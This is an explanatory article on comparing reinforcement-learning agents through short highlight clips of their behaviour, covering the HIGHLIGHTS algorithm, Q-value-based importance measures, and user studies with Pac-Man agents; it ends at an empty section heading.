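# Comparing reinforcement-learning agents by highlights of their behaviour

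## What a highlight is and why agents are compared by watching them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Developers train these agents to play games, control robots and vehicles, and recommend medical treatment. After training, someone has to judge the agent, either by measuring how much reward it collects on average or by watching it act.

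A highlight is a short clip of an agent's behaviour around one selected moment, and a few highlights shown together form a summary. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) proposed having an algorithm pick the clips, and compared the resulting summaries to the videos that sports scouting agencies cut from a player's games. They noted that scouting videos tend to show only what went well, whereas they wanted summaries of agents to include failures too.

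### An agent that plays Pac-Man

Amir and Amir tested the idea on agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player moves through a maze eating pellets while ghosts chase it. A small pellet earns 10 points and a large "power pellet" earns 50. For a short time after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, it can also eat the ghosts, earning 200 points for each. The ghosts chase Pac-Man 80% of the time and otherwise move at random. The agent's design comes from *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), where an episode, meaning one complete game, ends when a ghost catches Pac-Man or after 2,000 steps.

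The *state* is the situation at one time step. A complete Pac-Man state lists where Pac-Man, the ghosts and the remaining pellets are, what each ghost's previous move was, and whether each ghost is edible. Torrey and Taylor count 1,293 locations in the maze, so placing Pac-Man and four ghosts independently already gives about 3.6 quadrillion arrangements, before any pellets. No program can keep a table that long. Their agent works instead from seven numbers for each possible move, all to do with distances. (The nearest food pellet's distance after the move is the kind of quantity they have in mind.)

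An *action* is a move up, down, left or right that isn't blocked by a wall. The points are the reward. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can give either a single action, $\pi(s)$, or a probability for each action, $\pi(a|s)$. A *trajectory* is a sequence of consecutive states and the actions taken in them.

The least obvious of the basic terms is the *Q-value*. $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Suppose Pac-Man stands at a junction with a ghost close by on the left and half the pellets still uneaten on the right. The agent might hold $Q(s,\text{left}) = 150$ and $Q(s,\text{right}) = 1{,}400$, and a trained agent normally takes the action with the higher value. In the Pac-Man agent each Q-value is a weighted sum of the seven numbers $f_i$,

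$$Q(s,a) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i f_i(s,a),$$

and learning consists of adjusting the weights $w_i$. The Q-values are therefore only as good as the training that produced them. This matters for highlights, because the best-known methods use the agent's own Q-values to decide which moments a viewer gets to see.

Researchers usually combine these in a Markov decision process, which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a transition function $Tr(s,a,s')$. The transition function gives the probability that taking $a$ in $s$ leads to $s'$, which accounts for the ghosts' random moves.

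### What an average score leaves out

Researchers usually compare agents by averaging their scores over many games. Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. On Torrey and Taylor's scale, an agent that moves at random averages 250 points and a perfect game is worth 5,600, so the best of the three gets about two thirds of the way from random play to a perfect score. If only the score matters and future games will resemble past ones, these averages are enough to compare the agents, and nobody needs to watch them play.

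Often one of those conditions fails. An average pools every situation, so it doesn't show where the agent loses points. An agent could reach 2,700 by clearing pellets steadily and ignoring the ghosts, or by hunting ghosts skilfully but dying early. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) built such a case in Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. One of their agents trained for 2,000 episodes with reduced perception of oncoming cars and averaged 55,000 points over ten games. Another had normal perception but half the training, and averaged 50,000. An agent with normal perception and full training averaged 110,000. The two weaker agents score similarly, but one has a specific blind spot and the other is generally undertrained, a difference that would matter to anyone planning to use one of them on a busier road. Driving agents with nearly equal crash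 rates can also have different weaknesses.

The reward may also not be what the user cares about. Amitai and Amir point out that there is often no ground truth about which of two agents is better. For example, one buyer of a self-driving car wants as much safety as possible, while another would give up some of it to arrive sooner. Their second test domain, a simulated highway, has three agents that all earn reward for avoiding collisions. One also earns reward for driving fast with a clear lane ahead, another for keeping away from all the nearest vehicles, and the third for driving fast in the rightmost lane. Each agent's score comes from its own reward function, so comparing the scores would not help a buyer choose between them.

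Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call a difference between policies ability-based when one is simply better trained, and preference-based when both do the task competently in different ways. They trained agents to merge into a lane that another car occupies, and varied how heavily the reward function weighted progress along the road. The agent slowed down and merged behind the other car when the weight was low, and sped up and merged in front when it was higher.

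Averages can reveal differences in how agents drive. Gajcin and colleagues confirmed that their agents drove differently by plotting the average speed and the average distance between the cars at the moment of merging. But the researchers knew what to measure because they had built the difference in themselves. A user comparing two unfamiliar agents does not know whether to ask about speed, lane choice or following distance, and watching the agents drive is one way to find out.

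### Three uses for watching

The viewer's purpose also matters. *Agent strategy summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) names three purposes: choosing between agents, working alongside one, and deciding how much autonomy to grant it (or whether to approve its strategy at all). Their longer treatment, *Summarizing agent strategies* (2019), gives examples of the first two: a person choosing between voice assistants such as Siri, Cortana and Alexa, and a surgeon who has to be familiar with a surgical robot's strategy to work with it. For autonomy, the self-driving car is again the natural example. Amir and Amir argue that a driver who can anticipate where the car copes badly is more ready to take over there.

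These purposes require different knowledge. To choose between two agents, a viewer needs to see only the situations in which they differ. The surgeon has to predict what the robot will do next, even in situations where another robot would do the same. Someone setting the limits of a machine's autonomy needs to know about its failures, even rare ones, but not about a competitor's. Amir and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the best summary therefore depends on the purpose. For finding the blind spots of a search-and-rescue robot, it would show the states where the choice of action matters most, and for picking one robot out of several, it would show the states where they act differently. Because the purposes differ, a summary that helps people pick the better agent may not help them supervise one.

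### Choosing k clips

Amir and Amir put the task of making a summary into a formal statement. Start from execution traces, that is, recordings of the agent acting. From these choose a set of $k$ trajectories

$$T = \langle t_1, \dots, t_k \rangle,$$

each made of $l$ consecutive states with the actions taken in them,

$$t = \langle (s_i, a_i), \dots, (s_{i+l-1}, a_{i+l-1}) \rangle.$$

The number $k$ is the budget, which represents the time and effort the viewer can spare. The clip length $l$ provides context, because a single state and its action would mean little on their own. For example, watching a self-driving car for one second reveals almost nothing about how it drives.

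For Pac-Man, the budget was five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games. If every game had run to Torrey and Taylor's limit of 2,000 steps, the recordings would hold 100,000 steps and the viewer would see one step in 500. If the games were a tenth as long, the viewer would still see only 2% of the steps. Because the viewer sees so little of what the agent did, the choice of clips matters a great deal.

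The formal statement is silent on what makes one set of clips better than another. Amitai and Amir complete it with an importance function $Im$, which assigns a score to candidate trajectories, and define the summary as the set with the highest score:

$$\mathbb{S} = \arg\max_{T} Im(T), \qquad |T| = k.$$

Almost all the disagreement in this field is about $Im$. Amir and Amir list several things it could reflect: how much a different action would have changed the outcome, how varied the clips are, and how often the agent meets states like those shown. Their HIGHLIGHTS algorithm uses the first, computed from Q-values. Amir and colleagues also suggest the reverse problem of finding the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering every region of the state space. The viewing time is then no longer fixed, and for a complicated agent even the smallest adequate summary could be too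 long to watch.

Amir and colleagues divide strategy summarisation into three parts: representing states in terms a person can follow, selecting the states worth showing, and designing the interface. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same division. The first and last parts are easy in Pac-Man, because the state is already a picture and a clip is already a video. An agent that gives investment advice has no such picture, so its summary might have to consist of plots of financial trends with the agent's decisions listed beside them. Gajcin and colleagues consider dependence on visual input a limitation of summaries in general.

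### Why not show whole games?

Amir and Amir have two objections to showing complete episodes and letting viewers draw their own conclusions. Much of what an agent does is dull, as when a self-driving car sits in traffic for an hour. Long recordings also take time and attention, so people give up or let their minds wander and may miss an important moment.

Some of the situations that matter most are very rare, and unselected footage shows them only about as often as they occur. Amir and colleagues mention a child running after a ball and a nearby car's tyre exploding, which even an experienced driver may never have encountered. A viewer who watches from the beginning until time runs out also sees only the opening of the first game, when Pac-Man's maze is still full of pellets. Amir and Amir used this kind of summary as a baseline in their experiments.

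One advantage of whole episodes is that they show how often situations occur. Somebody who watches twenty complete games learns roughly how often Pac-Man gets cornered. If they instead watched five selected clips, one of which showed Pac-Man cornered, they could not tell whether this happens in every game or in one out of fifty. Amir and Amir acknowledge this and say that a summary should convey how likely its situations are, so that viewers do not give single events too much or too little weight, but the formal statement above includes nothing that would do so.

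### One decision or the whole policy

Highlights belong to the wider field of explainable reinforcement learning. Much of that field produces *local* explanations, which account for one decision, usually after the fact. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's latest move. Highlights are a *global* explanation, which describes the policy as a whole. Amir and colleagues give the example of an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation would say why it prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, whereas a global summary would show a range of patients and the treatment the agent would assign to each.

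Someone must choose a decision before a local explanation can be given for it. This suits a doctor with a patient in front of her, but it helps less when a hospital is deciding whether to adopt the system. Explaining many decisions doesn't solve the problem if nobody knows which ones to pick. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) makes a similar point about robots: local explanations can be informative in certain scenarios but fail to convey the overall strategy. Highlights show what the agent does, but the viewer has to guess why. Amir and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary and suggest attaching local explanations to the clips in a summary.

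### Entropy

Q-values are one source of importance scores. Another is how firmly the agent settles on an action, and Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, name both among the established ways of finding important states. The usual measure of firmness is *entropy*, a number for how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a policy in state $s$ it is

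$$H(s) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a|s)\,\log_2 \pi(a|s).$$

In a corridor, Pac-Man can go only left or right. If the policy picks each with probability 0.5, each term is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. If it goes left with probability 0.9, the terms are about 0.14 and 0.33, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If it always goes left, the entropy is zero. At a crossroads with four equally likely moves, the entropy is 2 bits, so anyone comparing a corridor with a crossroads should first divide each entropy by the maximum for the number of moves available.

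Low entropy means only that the agent strongly favours a few actions, which may be bad ones. For example, an agent that walks into the same ghost every time has zero entropy while it does so.

Entropy also has a practical limitation. Many trained agents always take the action with the highest Q-value, so their entropy is zero in every state and useless for comparison. A common fix is to turn the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each Q-value and divides by the sum. Gajcin and colleagues use softmax to gauge a policy's confidence in its choice. The resulting entropy depends on the units of reward. Two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, which gives an entropy of 0.84 bits. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the Q-values become 10 and 0 and the entropy drops below 0.001 bits, although the agent behaves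 exactly as before. When two agents have learned from differently scaled rewards, their entropies are comparable only after their Q-values have been put on a common scale.

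## How important moments are selected

HIGHLIGHTS treats a moment as important if the agent's choice of action makes a large difference to what follows. Amir and Amir illustrate this with a car journey. In a city, taking one turn or the next leads to about the same arrival time, so the choice hardly matters, whereas a driver who misses a motorway exit may arrive much later. They compute the importance of a state as its highest Q-value minus its lowest:

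$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The junction in the earlier Pac-Man example, with Q-values of 150 and 1,400, has an importance of 1,250. If both directions had Q-values of about 900, its importance would be close to zero.

Since $Q^\pi(s,a)$ assumes that the agent follows $\pi$ after the first action, $I(s)$ measures how much expected return the agent loses by taking the worst action for one step, after which it can try to recover. A car that leaves the exit lane a kilometre before the exit can still move back, so by this measure the exit becomes important only at the last chance to take it. Decisions carried out over many steps, such as which half of the maze to clear first, tend to score low at every step even if they decide the game. Amir and Amir suggest scoring whole trajectories as well as single states, and *Know your Trajectory* (2025) proposes a way to do so.

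### A formula borrowed from teaching

Before the formula was used to select highlights, Torrey and Taylor used it to decide when a trained agent should advise a student agent that is still learning. The teacher watches the student play and may tell it the right action in at most $n$ states. Torrey and Taylor had the teacher save its advice for states where $I(s)$ reached a threshold $t$, instead of using it all in the first $n$ states, because the choice of move matters little at some moments of a game and can decide the outcome at others. When they plotted $I(s)$ over a typical Pac-Man game, it peaked every so often and was lower in between, which is the pattern that makes saving advice useful.

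The formula is credited to Clouse's 1996 doctoral dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, which used it to approximate how confident a learner was in a given state. Torrey and Taylor applied it to the teacher's Q-values, and argued that when the values come from a fully trained agent, it is a better measure of importance than of confidence. Early in training, a wide spread of Q-values may mean only that the learner has come to prefer one action, rightly or wrongly. HIGHLIGHTS uses the Q-values of the agent it summarises, which may be an expert or a beginner.

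The two uses also differ in timing. A teacher needs a threshold because it has to decide immediately, before the student moves on. A summary can change until the last simulation ends, so HIGHLIGHTS can keep a running list of the best moments without using a threshold.

### HIGHLIGHTS step by step

With Amir and Amir's settings ($k=5$, $l=40$ and 50 simulated games), the algorithm works as follows:

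1. **Simulate.** The agent plays a game with its trained policy. The algorithm holds the latest 40 states and actions in memory and drops the oldest one at each step.
2. **Score.** At every step, it computes $I(s)$ from the agent's Q-values.
3. **Keep the top five.** While the summary has fewer than five clips, any state can enter. After that, a state enters only if its score beats the lowest score in the summary, and the clip with that lowest score drops out.
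4. **Add context.** Ten steps after accepting a state, the algorithm saves the contents of its memory as the clip. The clip then has 29 states before the chosen one, the chosen state itself and ten states after it.
5. **Enforce a gap.** Having accepted a state, the algorithm accepts no other until 50 steps have passed. Two clips from the same game therefore never overlap.

Most of each clip comes before the chosen state, so the viewer sees more of how the agent reached that state than of what happened afterwards.

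The summary starts empty, so the algorithm adds clips at steps 1, 51, 101, 151 and 201 regardless of their scores. Higher-scoring clips replace them as the games go on.

Because of the gap, the final summary contains only roughly the five most important moments. Suppose a ghost closes in on Pac-Man and the importance rises from 300 to 380 to 470 over three steps, while the lowest score in the summary is 290. The algorithm accepts the state that scored 300 and then skips the one that scored 470. The clip still shows the climax, which falls within the ten states that follow, but it keeps the score of 300, so a less important moment that scores 310 can later replace it.

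Amir and Amir accepted an online procedure of this kind because it takes less time and memory, and because a developer can build it into the agent's training. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) instead recorded 10,000 steps of each of their Pac-Man agents, ranked all the states by importance, and filled the summary from the top of the list, with ten states of context on either side of each selected state. Because all the states are ranked first, a state where importance peaks can't lose its place in the summary to the state just before it.

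### Keeping the clips varied

The five most important moments of a game may all look alike. If being cornered by a ghost always scores highest, HIGHLIGHTS will show only that. Amir and Amir's second algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes the comparison in the third step. It finds the state in the summary most similar to the new one, and replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important.

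Suppose the summary holds three cornerings with importance scores of 480, 470 and 450, a power pellet with 300 and a quiet junction with 200. If a fourth cornering scores 460, HIGHLIGHTS drops the junction to make room for it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares the new cornering with the most similar state in the summary. If that is the cornering that scored 470, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV rejects the new one because its score is lower. The junction stays until a more important state that resembles it appears.

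Amir and Amir suggest measuring how closely two states resemble each other by the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the lists of numbers that describe them. Huber and colleagues computed this distance on their agents' raw input, which consisted of four screen images of 84 by 84 pixels. Two screens can be close by this measure and still require different moves, because a ghost takes up only a few pixels.

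HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also never compares clips already in the summary with each other, so duplicates among them stay, like the three cornerings in the example. Huber and colleagues avoided this by rejecting any state too similar to one already chosen or to its surrounding clip. To set the cut-off, they measured the similarity between every pair in a random sample of 1,000 states. They tried different percentiles of the results and settled on 3%, which left no obvious duplicates.

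Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use another method to avoid near-duplicate clips. When a new clip would exceed the budget of $k$, they keep the $k$ of the $k+1$ clips that maximize the product of the largest and smallest distances between any two clips. Two near-duplicates make the smallest distance almost zero, which makes the product almost zero too, so the method usually drops one of them.

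### Three ways to measure the gap

Highest minus lowest, or the *range*, is one of several ways to turn a state's Q-values into a single number. Huber and colleagues subtract the second-highest value instead:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \operatorname*{second\text{-}highest}_a\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the mean over all the available actions:

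$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

They call a state critical when this number exceeds a threshold $t$, and show people the critical states to help them decide how much to trust a robot.

These measures can disagree about which of two states matters more. Take two states with four actions each:

| | Q-values | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second-highest | Highest minus mean |
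|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100, 95, 90, 10 | 90 | 5 | 26.25 |
| State B | 60, 20, 15, 10 | 50 | 40 | 33.75 |

State A has three good moves and one terrible one, as when Pac-Man is at a crossroads with a ghost down one path. State B has only one good move. The range ranks A higher, but the other two measures rank B higher.

Each measure gives the loss in value from a different mistake. The range is the loss from choosing the worst possible move. Highest minus second-highest is the loss from the mildest mistake, choosing the second-best move. Highest minus mean is the average loss from choosing a move at random. Huang and colleagues justify this last measure on the grounds that a state is critical if acting randomly there would turn out much worse than acting optimally.

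The choice of measure depends on the purpose of the summary. State B is the more useful clip for judging skill, because an agent moving at random would find the one good move there only one time in four, whereas it would avoid the ghost in state A three times out of four. But someone who wants to know where the agent could do the most damage has reason to prefer state A, where the worst move loses 90 points, compared with 50 in state B.

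Before anyone used the range for highlights, Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, criticised it for depending only on the highest and lowest Q-values. Four evenly spaced Q-values can have the same range as three near the top and one far below. They proposed replacing the range with either the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. Both use every value. The mean absolute deviation gives less weight to extreme values and makes a threshold easier to tune.

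Neither replacement changes the ranking in the example. The variance is about 1,367 for A and 392 for B, and the mean absolute deviation is about 31.9 for A and 16.9 for B. Both measures treat distances above and below the mean alike, so a state with values 100, 10, 10 and 10, where one move saves Pac-Man, has the same variance as a state with values 100, 100, 100 and 10, where one move kills it. The difference between the highest and second-highest values is 90 in the first state and zero in the second.

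### States with many absurd actions

The range of Q-values works poorly as a measure of importance when an agent has many actions, because some of them will be terrible in almost every state, such as swerving a car off the road. The lowest Q-value then reflects a move the agent would never choose, and nearly every state looks important. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness, but it had little effect in their version of Pac-Man, which has at most four moves in any state.

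Huber and colleagues ran into the problem in the Atari version of the game, which has nine actions: the four directions, the four diagonals and doing nothing. Several of these overlap. For example, "left" and "up-left" have the same effect in many places. Two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. An agent that rarely tries an action learns little about its value, so the lowest Q-value in a state could be arbitrarily low. They therefore switched to the highest Q-value minus the second-highest.

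Measuring a moment's importance as the highest action value minus the second-highest has a weakness in Pac-Man. Suppose a ghost has cornered Pac-Man and the only way out is left. An agent that has learned the value of both "left" and "up-left" might give them 100 and 99, and the other seven actions 10. Highest minus second-highest is then only 1, although seven of the nine actions lead to disaster. Highest minus lowest is 90, and highest minus mean is about 70. Highest minus second-highest works best when the actions have different effects.

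Subtracting the mean is a compromise, but its result depends on how many bad actions the designer happened to include. Adding 16 more actions worth 10 points each to both states in the table raises highest minus mean to 77.25 for A and 46.75 for B, so this measure now ranks A higher, as the range does. Highest minus second-highest stays at 5 for A and 40 for B because the good moves haven't changed.

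One extreme value can dominate the range of Q-values. Sequeira and Gervasio trained a Frogger agent that received a punishment of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the reward for getting a frog safely across. Jumping towards the water had a far lower Q-value than any other move, so the range would be huge whenever a frog was at the river's edge, whatever else was happening. A summary that selected moments by this range would probably consist of frogs standing there. Yet in 2,000 test games this agent never died in the river, while cars hit it 3,604 times.

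### Agents with wrong Q-values

All these measures assume that the Q-values are accurate, so a badly trained agent may produce the wrong highlights. For example, a Pac-Man agent that has not yet learned that ghosts are dangerous might have Q-values of 150, 148 and 147 for its possible moves when a ghost corners it. The importance is then only 3, so the algorithm leaves out a moment that any human viewer would want to see.

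Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem and give it as one possible reason why viewers in their experiments showed no clear preference for highlights of the two weaker agents. For such agents, the formula roughly measures the learner's confidence, which is what Clouse used it for. That can still be informative. If a car's most important moments include stopping at an empty crossing, the viewer learns that something went wrong in its training. Huang and colleagues treat both such false alarms and missing critical states as reasons not to use a robot. But a missing state is hard to interpret in a summary of five clips. Red lights may be absent because the agent gives them no importance, or because five other moments scored slightly higher.

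Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents as one remedy, but they did not test it. A good agent's Q-values could then give a high score to a cornering that scores low under the beginner's values.

Another way to select important moments is to measure the stakes directly. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes a state's *true criticality*, the reward lost when the agent takes some number of random actions there, from a *proxy*, a score that is quick to calculate while the agent is running. The researchers compared the two over 1,000 episodes for each number of random actions and found that the relationship was often very noisy, so a higher proxy did not always go with a higher true criticality. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports significant limits to how well its proxy predicts true criticality,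 but still uses the proxy to estimate how many random actions an agent can take before the expected damage exceeds a threshold that the user sets.

This kind of test would not depend on the agent's Q-values, and taking several random actions in a row could also reveal mistakes that a single step would not. However, it needs a simulator and many extra runs. It also measures the loss relative to how the agent normally plays, so if a beginner plays the cornered position no better than chance, random moves do no worse and the position again seems unimportant.

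### Agents on different scales

Torrey and Taylor noticed that each of their teachers had its own range of importance values. This makes no difference for a single summary. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every Q-value and importance score by ten, so the states stay in the same order and HIGHLIGHTS picks the same clips. Adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state has no effect either, because it cancels in the subtraction.

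The scale does matter when the threshold is fixed. If two agents play identically but one learned from rewards ten times as large, a state that scores 30 for one agent scores 300 for the other, and a threshold of 50 makes the state critical for only one of them. Comparing agents with Huang and colleagues' threshold therefore requires setting $t$ separately for each agent or rescaling the Q-values first. Combining several agents' scores also requires rescaling, since the agent with the largest numbers would almost entirely determine a plain average.

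An easy correction is to replace each score with its rank among that agent's own states, so that the top 1% of one agent's moments count the same as the top 1% of another's. However, ranks discard the size of the scores, so the top moments of an agent for which little is ever at stake will look as important as any other agent's.

Rescaling cannot help when agents have learned different goals. Huber and colleagues trained one Pac-Man agent on the ordinary score, one on a reward given only for eating power pellets, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Ghosts matter to the power-pellet agent only because being caught would leave it with fewer power pellets to eat later. Summaries made separately for each agent may therefore show different situations, so the viewer has to compare how one agent deals with ghosts to how another collects pellets.

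### Important moments and successful ones

Amir and Amir wanted their summaries, unlike scouting videos, to show an agent's behaviour whether or not it succeeded. But Sequeira and Gervasio describe the clips that HIGHLIGHTS selects as "representative of the agent's best performance". Either description can be right, depending on the agent.

Importance depends on the differences between a state's Q-values, not on their level, which reflects how well the agent is doing. A state with values of 900 and 400 has an importance of 500, and so does one with values of 60 and −440. Pac-Man in a quiet maze full of pellets, with values of 900, 890 and 880, is doing very well, but the state's importance is only 20. Sequeira and Gervasio define separate categories for favourable and adverse moments by comparing the value of a state with the values of the states that can follow it. The importance formula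 does not include this comparison or anything that happens after the agent moves.

The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, which is the best action available if its Q-values are accurate. A summary of a strong agent therefore shows it making the right choice in the situations where a wrong choice would lose the most reward. Many of these situations are also opportunities. Amir and Amir list the chance to eat a power pellet or a ghost among the important states of the game, alongside close encounters with ghosts, and the summary of their best agent showed it escaping ghosts and eating the pellets that let it hunt them. Sequeira and Gervasio's description fits this agent, and its summary would look much like a scouting video.

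With a weak agent, the same formula can select failures. If the Q-values are accurate enough to show that the choice of move matters but not to identify the best one, the viewer will see a mistake. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV's summary of Amir and Amir's least-trained agent included a clip of a ghost eating Pac-Man, and viewers often mentioned it when they explained why they preferred the other agent. A strong agent's summary can also include a failure, because the ghosts are partly random and even the best move sometimes ends in death.

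Even when the Q-values are accurate, however, the formula tends to leave out positions where failure is already unavoidable. Once Pac-Man has no way out, every move is about equally bad. The Q-values might be 5, 4 and 3, so the importance is only 2. The hopeless position can then appear only in the clip around an earlier, more important state. In Amir and Amir's settings, a clip ends ten steps after its chosen state, so if the fatal mistake came 20 steps before the death, the viewer sees the mistake but not the death.

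Some later measures deliberately favour success. *Know your Trajectory* adds a term to the importance score for the agent's commitment to reaching its goal. It compares several versions of this term, including one based on entropy, and reports the most consistent results with the state's estimated value, which it uses to measure how close the agent is to the goal. When two states have the same spread of Q-values, the value-based term favours the one where the agent is already doing well. This suits someone who wants to see how an agent reaches its goal, but it makes clips of an agent in trouble less likely to appear.

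## Whether viewers can pick the better agent from highlights

Even if a selection rule finds an agent's most important moments, viewers may still misjudge how well it plays. Amir and Amir therefore tested their summaries on people in two experiments, using the Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents trained for longer score higher on average, so there is a correct answer whenever viewers choose the better of two.

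### The task

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They read a tutorial on the rules of the game and had to pass a quiz. They then saw summaries of two agents, both made by the same method, and chose the agent they would like to play for them. The videos did not show the score. Each correct choice earned 10 cents on top of a base payment of $1.50. Participants also explained their choices and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 7.

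Three agents make three pairs, and each experiment compared three ways of making a summary, so everyone made nine choices, in random order. Amir and Amir expected the pairs to differ in difficulty:

| Agents compared | Difference in average score | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 400 episodes | 470 | High |
| 400 and 2,000 episodes | 1,094 | Medium |
| 200 and 2,000 episodes | 1,564 | Low |

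One baseline was the opening footage, cut into five clips. The other was five clips drawn at random from the agent's recorded games, so common situations were more likely to appear. Random clips are the more demanding baseline. Choosing them takes almost no effort, so computing importance is only worthwhile if HIGHLIGHTS does better than they do.

In a second task, participants saw two summaries of the same agent, made by different methods, and rated which was more helpful for judging what the agent could do.

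### How to read an odds ratio

Amir and Amir report their results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the probability $p$ of choosing correctly divided by the probability of choosing wrongly:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 50% of viewers choose correctly, the odds are 1, and if 80% do, the odds are 4. An odds ratio divides the odds under one method by the odds under another, so a ratio of 1 means the two methods do equally well.

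An odds ratio above 1 overstates the gain if it is read as a ratio of success rates. If half the viewers chose correctly with one method, an odds ratio of 12 in favour of another would mean that 92% chose correctly with it, less than twice as many. The gain also depends on the starting rate. An odds ratio of 2.4 raises a success rate of 50% to about 71%, but 80% only to about 91%. Amir and Amir treat ratios between 1.5 and 3 as small effects, between 3 and 5 as medium and above 5 as large.

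They estimated the ratios with logistic regression, a statistical model that here predicts the odds of a correct choice from the summary method and the pair of agents. They used a version that accounts for repeated answers from the same person.

### HIGHLIGHTS against opening clips and random clips

The forty people in the first experiment chose the better agent far more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with the opening clips. The odds ratio was 12.09, and the difference was significant for all three pairs.

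The advantage over random clips was much smaller, with an odds ratio of 2.38. If 60% of choices had been correct with random clips, that ratio would put HIGHLIGHTS at about 78%. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.001 for this result, but the test statistic beside it, a chi-squared of 6.93, corresponds to about 0.008. The result is significant either way.)

HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only for the pair of agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir's explanation is that the two weakest agents are so alike that people struggle to compare them with any summary, while the weakest and the strongest are so different that random clips are enough. Another possible reason is the small number of participants, which could easily have caused the experiment to miss a moderate advantage. Each pair received only 40 answers per method, and with a true success rate of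 70%, chance alone would often move the observed rate by up to 14 percentage points in either direction.

Participants also tended to find HIGHLIGHTS more helpful. On a scale where 4 means no preference and 7 a strong preference for HIGHLIGHTS, the median rating was 6 against the opening clips and 5 against random clips. The preference was significant only for summaries of the best agent, where the medians were 7 and 6. Inaccurate Q-values may explain the weaker preference for the other agents' highlights. A simpler explanation, which Amir and Amir also offer, is that the weakest agent had few skills to show, so its summaries looked much the same whichever method made them.

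### Adding variety

In the second experiment, Amir and Amir recruited 48 people and replaced the opening clips with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version of the algorithm that keeps the clips varied. For the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes, which were the hardest pair to choose between, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. There was no significant difference for the other two pairs.

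Part of this advantage may come from plain HIGHLIGHTS doing unusually poorly on the hardest pair, where it did worse than in the first experiment. Amir and Amir point out that every participant used both methods, so inattentive participants should have done worse with both. The difference also remained significant when they pooled the HIGHLIGHTS answers from the two experiments.

Both algorithms did better than random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS did not depend on the pair. Dividing 5.15 by 3.06 gives about 1.7, a rough estimate of how much variety improved the odds across all the pairs. This is well below the 4.2 for the hardest pair, so quoting only the 4.2 exaggerates the general benefit of variety.

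Participants did not clearly notice the improvement. They leaned towards HIGHLIGHTS-DIV when judging summaries of the 400-episode agent, but not significantly (p = 0.1), and had no preference when judging those of the 2,000-episode agent.

### What viewers based their choices on

In their written explanations, participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries usually named a skill they had seen, such as eating ghosts, when they compared the best agent with either of the others. They did this less often when comparing the two weakest agents, and tended instead to give a general impression or describe the state of the maze. One participant preferred an agent because it had "more of the screen cleared". Others favoured the agent that moved as they would have moved.

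Every missing pellet has earned the agent points, so viewers can partly infer the hidden score from how empty the maze looks. But the emptiness also depends on when in the game the clip begins, so a weak agent filmed late could appear to have achieved more than a strong agent filmed early.

The opening clips misled viewers most when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers saw the best agent take more risks early in the game. One participant predicted that the best agent's "risky turns" would end its game first. The opening clips did not show that this agent was also good at escaping and hunting ghosts. An agent has to go near ghosts to hunt them, so a viewer who sees only the approach may reasonably call it reckless.

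In the second experiment, the clip of a ghost eating the 200-episode agent influenced many choices between the two weakest agents. One participant reasoned that this agent "gets caught by the ghosts at least once", so the other might have the better game. The participant chose correctly, but the evidence was weak. The 400-episode agent gets caught too, because every game that stays within the step limit ends with a capture. If the algorithm had included a capture only in the 400-episode agent's summary, the same reasoning would have led people to the wrong agent. Other participants chose the 400-episode agent for a better reason, having seen it eat ghosts.

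### Confidence and accuracy

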